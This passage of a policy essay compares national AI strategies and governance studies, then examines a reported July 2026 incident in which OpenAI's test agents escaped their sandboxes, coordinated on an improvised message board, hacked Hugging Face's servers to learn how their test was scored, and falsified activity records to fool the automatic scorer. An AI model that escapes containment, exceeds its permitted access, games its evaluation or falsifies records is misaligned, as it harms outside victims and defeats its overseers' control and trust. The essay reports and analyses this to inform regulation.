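Azin and Zandhessami describe their sample as "15-20" strategies published between 2017 and 2025, but the 20 in their table all date from 2017 to 2021. Their study shows that early strategies seldom explained how rules would make AI ethical, but it doesn't cover later ones, which may do better.

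*A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), an older study, shows how much the result for one country can depend on the method. It rated 34 strategies on whether they discussed ethics, bias, transparency and trust, then assigned each country to the nearest of three groups. It put China in the group with none of the four, although the State Council's 2017 plan has a whole clause on laws and ethical norms. Russia was in the group with all four, which surprised the researchers.

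Denford and colleagues also, unusually, count interoperability as one of six parts of AI governance. China, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were in the group that covered all six. Australia, Poland and Sweden were in a group that covered security and risks but left out interoperability. Governments that expected to sell AI abroad or shape the rules for it seem to have used the word most, though Denford and colleagues did not test that explanation.

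### Lists without an entry for catastrophe

None of these three studies has a category for catastrophic risk. Faveri and Bhasin's closest category is a goal about national security and law and order. Azin and Zandhessami have a category for national security but no separate one for safety. Denford and colleagues include "risks" and "AI security" without further detail. Iluobe and Selvan's African study has a similar problem because its single safety score also covers ethics.

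This scoring can hide differences between strategies. The sentence on non-aligned artificial general intelligence in Britain's 2021 strategy would probably score a 1 for "Safe and Responsible AI", and so would a sentence about reliable hospital software in another country's strategy.

The gap in Faveri and Bhasin's codebook is still weak evidence about the strategies themselves. They built the codebook from patterns they noticed while reading, so they would probably have added a code if dozens of governments had written about biological weapons. A sentence in one or two strategies would not have been enough. They suggest that future researchers add codes for AI safety frameworks, which newer strategies emphasize more.

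The same gap limits what a reader can take from the most striking comparison of 2026. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for LSE Business Review, took the latest strategy of 56 countries from x.Machina, a database they co-founded. They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring did not rely on keywords, so two governments could come out as similar even if they used different vocabulary. Four clusters emerged:

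| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Denmark, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Mexico |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece, Peru |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, United Arab Emirates, Jamaica, Malawi |

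These four groups do not match the usual division of the world into American, European and Chinese models. EU members, for example, appear in all four. This supports Antoine and Chalmers' conclusion that the three models are a poor guide to what strategies emphasise.

They go too far when they add that the story will mislead anyone who uses it to anticipate regulation. Italy and Denmark are in the same cluster as the United States, but both are subject to the EU's AI Act. EU membership predicts a country's legal duties much better than the wording of its strategy does.

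A cluster's label describes what is typical of the group and may not fit every document in it. The American document in the sample, the 2025 action plan, is in the cluster labelled "climate and data", although it tells NIST to remove references to climate change from its risk framework. A score for how much a text engages with a theme also doesn't necessarily show whether the text supports or opposes it. Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that the choice of document matters too. The United States would have been elsewhere on their map if they had used the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026.

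### A list that includes weapons

A mapping project by MIT and CSET is more relevant, because its list of risks includes weapons, dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues the wrong goals. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the list has 24 entries, drawn from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks.

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to classify more than 950 laws, standards and other documents from the AGORA collection. According to CSET, they chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. In such a small sample, a risk that few governments write about may have appeared in only one document or none, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model recognises it.

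CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April that covered over 1,000 documents. According to a summary by learnbydoingwithsteven in the newsletter *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers also replaced a five-point scale with three levels (no, minimal and good coverage) and changed their instructions to make the model less overconfident.

| Most covered risks | Least covered risks |
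|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems, and attacks on them | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI agents interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Loss of economic and cultural value of human work |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The top entry covers attacks on AI systems, such as hidden instructions that make a chatbot leak data. A separate entry covers attacks that people carry out using AI, along with CBRN and other weapons. Neither column includes that separate entry, dangerous capabilities or misaligned goals, so all three rank between sixth and nineteenth of the 24. American lawmakers and agencies, who wrote most of the documents, have addressed catastrophic risk, but less often than privacy.

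"Governance failure" should not be in the table. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model did not interpret the term well enough for anyone to rely on its high ranking. A later version lists the term without that warning, but cautions that the model tends to overestimate coverage when a text uses the language of governance, as nearly every law does. For example, the model could classify a bill that creates an oversight board as a bill about the failure of oversight.

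The larger problem is the sample, which consists mostly of English-language documents from the United States. Most of them are federal, and many are proposals. The researchers say the results do not represent the rest of the world. The MIT AI Risk Initiative was still systematically checking the classifications, and describes its findings as only indicative.

### Coverage beside what experts fear

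Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks, which allows a rough comparison. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds between September and November 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years.

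The experts did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Coverage in the MIT map | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Middle | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Middle | 21.0% | 12% |
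| Concentration of power | Bottom five | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | Middle | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | Bottom five | Over 12% | 12% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Five stayed above 10 per cent even with practical efforts. These were the four in the table other than misaligned AI, plus inequality and unemployment, counted as one risk. None of the five is among the most covered risks in the map, and two are among the least covered.

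These percentages are probably too high. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe, with 800 million deaths in one case. The financial threshold of $100 billion is also low compared with a million deaths. Some experts may have pictured many smaller losses adding up to that amount, which is a different problem from an engineered virus.

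The order of the risks is more useful than the percentages, but the top two are too close to rank. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, includes the estimates for dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and misaligned AI.

The MIT researchers suggest that the documents and the experts differ because lawmakers write about risks for which they already have legal concepts, such as privacy. TechTarget similarly argues that governments respond fastest to dangers that fit existing security frameworks. The top ranking of attacks on AI systems fits that view. The rankings of privacy and transparency fit it less well, because regulators were familiar with both subjects long before anyone worried about AI and national security.

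A gap between coverage and concern can be reasonable when other laws already address the risk. For example, environmental law can limit a data centre's water use without mentioning AI, so a collection of AI documents would miss it. No older body of law deals with a model that deceives its testers, which makes moderate coverage of that risk more worrying than low coverage of pollution. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask the experts which remedies would work, so their ranking does not show governments where a new standard would do the most good.

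### Why a mention is not a rule

Even an accurate count of documents that mention biological weapons would reveal little about what developers have to do. Take five documents, and give each a 1 if it addresses the misuse of AI for such weapons:

| Document | Mention | What it obliges a frontier developer to do today |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 1 | Nothing, because the governor vetoed it |
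| President Biden's executive order (2023) | 1 | Nothing, because President Trump revoked it |
| America's AI Action Plan (2025) | 1 | Nothing; it gives tasks to federal agencies |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 1 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, or face a fine |
| The EU's AI Continent Action Plan (2025) | 0 | Nothing by itself |

This count includes four American documents and none from the EU, although the EU's AI Act binds the developers of the largest models. Only one of the four American documents binds any company.

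Users of the MIT map can exclude the vetoed bill by filtering for enacted documents, but they would still have to read the laws to find out whether one funds research on weapons misuse or penalises a developer that ignores it. A single clause that sets a test, a threshold and a fine adds only one to the total, even though it can constrain a developer more than a hundred pages of principles.

### What 24 countries have in place

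Qiao and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in their World Internet Conference report by looking for laws, institutions and records of action. They assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, divided into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a channel for reporting AI incidents. Laws and institutions had to exist by 31 August 2026. For some questions, they also required evidence from 2024 or later that officials had used a rule.

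Each country then received one of five tiers on each indicator. The top two count as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Writing and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Watching for signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | Over 40% |
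| Red teaming and tests of whole systems | Under 40% |
| Permissions and responsibility for AI agents | About a third |
| Data, supply chains and open-source models | Under 30% |
| Warning other countries and holding joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

The report's summary highlights three weak areas with shares under 30 per cent: deployment control, incident reporting, and the governance of data, supply chains and open-source models. The detailed results show at least three more, including cross-border warnings and the division of legal responsibility. The sample has 24 countries, so a fifth is about five countries.

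The contrast between the top and bottom rows is the most relevant finding here. Most of these governments are good at producing standards, and few have settled arrangements for holding back a dangerous system. But the top row is also easy to satisfy. A country reaches the second-highest tier for standards if it:

1. has any national AI standard, including an international one that it adopted unchanged;
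2. is a participating member of SC 42, the international AI committee;
3. has one further arrangement, such as a standard issued since 2024.

India's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024 would meet the first and third conditions. None of the conditions concerns what a standard contains, so a country could get full marks without any standard on weapons or loss of control.

Deployment control has a related weakness. One of its questions is whether a country has a system of approval, licensing or filing, and China's compulsory filing for public chatbots would count even though regulators use it mainly to check content. The red-teaming indicator gives credit for test results that domestic institutions publish, and its sources include companies' own reports, so a country with open developers can score well without requiring anyone to test.

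China is one of the 24 countries, so the report's origins matter. Two of its three leaders work in Beijing, at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the third works at Cambridge. All the organisations in the writing group are based in China. Chinese developers and foreign experts also contributed. The researchers published their criteria and gave no country an overall score or rank, which reduces the scope for favouritism, but their choice of questions could still favour a system built on filing and official notices.

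The researchers also counted EU regulations separately for France, Germany and Italy, so one EU law can raise the figures for three of the 24 countries. A "no" means only that they found no public evidence, which puts governments that publish little at a disadvantage. That may explain part of the gap between the 13 high-income countries and the rest.

The report also leaves out military AI, which it describes as an important part of the subject but outside its focus. It covers a terrorist's use of a commercial chatbot to plan a biological attack but not an army's autonomous weapons, which the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey had to consider under weapons and cyberattacks.

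## The plans compared on one incident: the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told them to. The incident was a cyberattack and a temporary loss of control. It also began inside a laboratory, with a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it tests whether government rules cover the internal use of such models.

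### What happened

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It kept the agents in sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network.

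OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had improvised a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

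Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents were therefore looking for a way to cheat. They had misunderstood the scoring, and OpenAI says the whole operation did nothing to improve their results.

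| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff open an incident and close some of the gaps |
| 8 July | The tests resume, and agents soon rebuild the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent |
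| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says the managers who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The company also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after improving the software with hindsight.

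The outside investigation is better evidence of what the agents did than of how OpenAI handled them. The investigators took no payment and read over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on site, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and their remit did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident.

### What the rules required in July 2026

The table below shows what each government's documents would have required of a developer in OpenAI's position. "Binding" means a law or regulation imposed the duty or gave officials the power. The table leaves out ordinary laws against hacking, which apply with or without an AI strategy.

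| Measure | China | US federal government | California | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** a test for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding if the company's own framework promises one | Binding | Voluntary |
| **Before:** a threshold | Absent | Voluntary, secret and unfinished | Binding, but the company sets it | Binding for who is covered; the developer decides what risk is acceptable | Absent |
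| **During:** containment of the model | Voluntary | Absent | Binding if the company's own framework promises it | Binding in general terms; the detail is in a voluntary code | Absent |
| **During:** official power to halt the test | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| **After:** a report to government | Binding for some incidents, probably not this one | Absent | Binding for some incidents, but not this one | Binding | Absent |
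| **After:** an independent check | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | Absent in July; the AI Office can order one since August | Voluntary |
| **After:** a penalty | Absent | Absent | Binding, for breaches of SB 53 | Absent in July; binding since August | Absent |

Since then, the White House accord of September 2026 has changed the American entry on containment to "voluntary". China has proposed a compulsory standard for agents, which could make some controls binding there.

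The Chinese entry on reporting is the least certain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. But China's binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public, and this incident involved a private test. TC260's emergency guidelines are voluntary and do not cover loss of control.

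### Why California's law did not apply

OpenAI is based in California, whose SB 53 was the most relevant American law. Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. O’Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds:

1. theft or alteration of a model's parameters, or unauthorised access to them, that causes death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk;
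3. loss of control that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe, so only the last category could have applied. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Even without this exclusion, it would have been debatable whether the category applied. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified parts of their activity records, but their stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not a person.

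Mission Local reported that an official from the emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson added that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Some limit is reasonable, because an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But a threshold that excludes 700 agents attacking another company for days is too high for a law meant to give early warning of a loss of control.

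SB 53 covers some of what happens inside a laboratory. According to CounselStack's text of the law, the emergency office sets up a confidential channel for large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials can therefore learn that a company considers its internal models risky without being told when one of them escapes.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener has an interest in saying so, and a means of shutdown does little good until someone notices a problem. His claim is more convincing on audits, since an auditor might have asked why the monitoring software was off during the riskiest tests.

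OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for strengthening SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the company wants rules that go beyond reporting.

### The lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes general grounds for the suit: that OpenAI's practices endanger the public and so amount to a "public nuisance", and that its safety promises were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

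Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warning signs from late May support that view, although their importance is easier to see now. Other companies do face the same problem, as OpenAI says, but that is a better argument for a common rule than for taking no action against OpenAI.

Because no specific rule exists, the court hearing the lawsuit has to decide after the event what a careful developer would have done, and OpenAI may learn what California expected of it only from a verdict. A written standard on containing dangerous tests would have helped both sides, because OpenAI could have followed it beforehand and a judge could now compare the company's conduct with it.

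### Europe's duty to report

Of the five, only the EU has a binding duty that seems to have covered the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be. It also notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers disagree, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Many of the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, and the main model in this incident never reached any market. The Commission may have an easier argument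 because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but that would not help in a case that involved only unreleased models.

Timing also weakened the European rules. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI found the agents. A European small-business association quoted by Tech Policy Press called this "an uncomfortable coincidence". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can now also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

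The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but this doesn't guarantee a prompt report. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission has confirmed receiving OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when it did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

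### What general commitments leave out

The break-in would probably have happened even if OpenAI had fully followed international standards on terminology, management, bias and data quality. Most interoperability standards probably wouldn't have prevented it either, although those on agents' identity might have helped investigators afterwards.

**Thresholds.** None of the five governments had set a public limit on how good at hacking a model may be, or a level at which a developer must tighten its security before further testing. California and the EU require developers to set and explain their own limits, while the risk grades from China's TC260 still have no cut-offs.

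**Duties before release.** Most of the binding rules apply when a product reaches the public, so the research model in this case would not have triggered China's registration of public chatbots or the EU's risk report. China's 2026 measures on ethics review are a partial exception, because they also apply to research.

The incident also complicates calls for more testing, because the test itself created the danger. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, as the American and British testing institutes sometimes do. A rule that requires tests for dangerous capabilities therefore needs a second rule for containing the model during the test. Of the documents compared here, only the EU's code comes close to such a rule, because it has developers assess and reduce the risk of losing control.

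**Incident reporting.** The most useful report would have been about the near miss in late May. If unauthorised internet access by an agent had been reportable within California's 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the break-in. Writing it might also have alerted the managers who later restarted the tests to the problem. This is speculative, because a company that doesn't recognise a warning sign won't report it, though a definition that names the event would make it easier to recognise.

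On this point, China and the EU are ahead of the US and the UK, at least in their written plans. Qiao and colleagues found that few governments have a working system.

OpenAI published a long account and let outsiders in, which American law did not require, so voluntary disclosure arguably worked. But the public learned about the German wiki from Reuters, months after it happened. KQED points out that silence from other developers doesn't mean they have had no such incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the case shows the need for better duties to share information.

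**Authority to stop.** No official in any of the five had a specific power under AI rules to halt the test. A Chinese ministry could probably stop a Chinese company with a telephone call, but it would need to know something was wrong. A government order would also have been slow compared with the agents, which went from finding a way into Hugging Face to controlling parts of its network in about two days.

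People inside the company have to be able to stop a run immediately. OpenAI has since made clearer rules on who can halt a run and who can approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could make such a rule compulsory and check that staff follow it. Officials would have more to contribute to the decision to restart. OpenAI made that decision alone on 8 July, three days after opening a security incident.

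The Chinese framework and the American and British arrangements all rely on developers to invite outsiders to check their systems. OpenAI did so, but it decided what the outsiders could examine. METR now wants independent investigations of the root causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour, and of whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months. In July 2026, none of the five governments could have ordered one under its AI rules. The EU now has the clearest power to do so.

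On this incident, Britain's position was closer to China's than to the EU's, so the gaps do not divide neatly between China and the West. Britain and China both had capable testers and sensible advice but few duties. The EU was the exception because it had written a law. TC260's current framework describes the agents' behaviour in more detail than the American action plan does.

### The case for general wording

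One defence is that a strategy should set the agenda and leave the details to experts. According to the European think tank interface, the EU's code was a response to the problem that overly specific rules become obsolete before they apply. The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* defends the Chinese planners on similar grounds. A spokesperson for California's governor made a related argument about SB 53, telling Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated".

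This argument is convincing for numbers, since a legislature could not keep up with tests that go out of date as fast as Britain's cyber ranges, but it is much less convincing for the rest. A duty to report an escaped agent does not become obsolete when models improve, and if anything becomes more useful. Some of the missing details also aren't technical. A committee of engineers can specify how to test a sandbox, but it cannot give a regulator the power to enter a laboratory or fine its owner. If a strategy leaves decisions about such powers to a standards body, nobody will make them.

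The experts also have to finish the standards, and much of the European, American and Chinese work on them is still incomplete. A law that can be updated has the same weakness if nobody updates it. All of this was hard to foresee in full, but eight members of Congress had called the risks behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" only two years before the break-in.

A second argument is that the science of measurement is immature. Even the international network of testing institutes has not settled basic questions. A limit based on a poor test could be worse than none. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned in his veto message that a law focused on only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", KQED reports.

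OpenAI's findings support this argument. When the company later tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the test used the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. A regulator could therefore have got very different results for the same model, depending on the setup. Anyone who sets a pass mark for loss of control should have to explain which setup counts.

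But many useful duties don't depend on a capability score. Whether an agent reached the internet from a sealed environment is a question of fact, and so is whether monitoring was on. Britain's pending cyber security bill, for example, would require essential services to report serious attacks regardless of the attackers' skill. Immature measurement is a good reason to delay limits on capability, but not rules on reporting, monitoring or the power to stop a system.

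Supporters of interoperability can argue that shared terms and tests must come before any limit. If each country defines an incident differently, a developer has to write several reports about one event, and regulators can't compare them. A Tech Policy Press article on the EU's influence treats evaluations, documentation and incident reports as connected steps, in which written evidence makes test results useful to other companies and regulators. On this view, the later steps depend on a standard format for test results.

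The argument is strong where countries want to rely on each other's work. Hugging Face was an American company, but the next victim could be a hospital in another country, whose government would need a report it could understand. But countries can act without common terms. The EU and California chose different computation thresholds, and developers have had to work under both. A common definition that copied California's exclusion of safety evaluations would not have helped in this case, and it would miss the same kind of event in every country that adopted it.

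The last defence is that work on bias and robustness builds the institutions that governments will need to handle catastrophic risk. A government that has trained auditors, set up laboratories and persuaded companies to open their records is better prepared for a new danger than one starting from nothing. Concordia AI makes a version of this argument about China's emergency guidelines. Perhaps the best example is NIST, which was writing voluntary guidance on trustworthy AI before the US AI Safety Institute existed and could then house it.

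Robustness work probably carries over best, because people who know how attackers fool a model also know something about containing one. Bias work builds habits of documentation and outside scrutiny. Neither guarantees access to a developer's internal tests. Britain's testing institute is skilled but has no guarantee of hearing about incidents. Building institutions first makes sense if a government also plans to give them powers, and it could at least specify in its strategy which powers and by when.

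These four arguments justify vague wording about test scores more than about responsibilities. In 2017 or 2021, few drafters could have written a sensible threshold for an agent's hacking skill, but drafters could have required developers to report losing control of a system and named the office to call.
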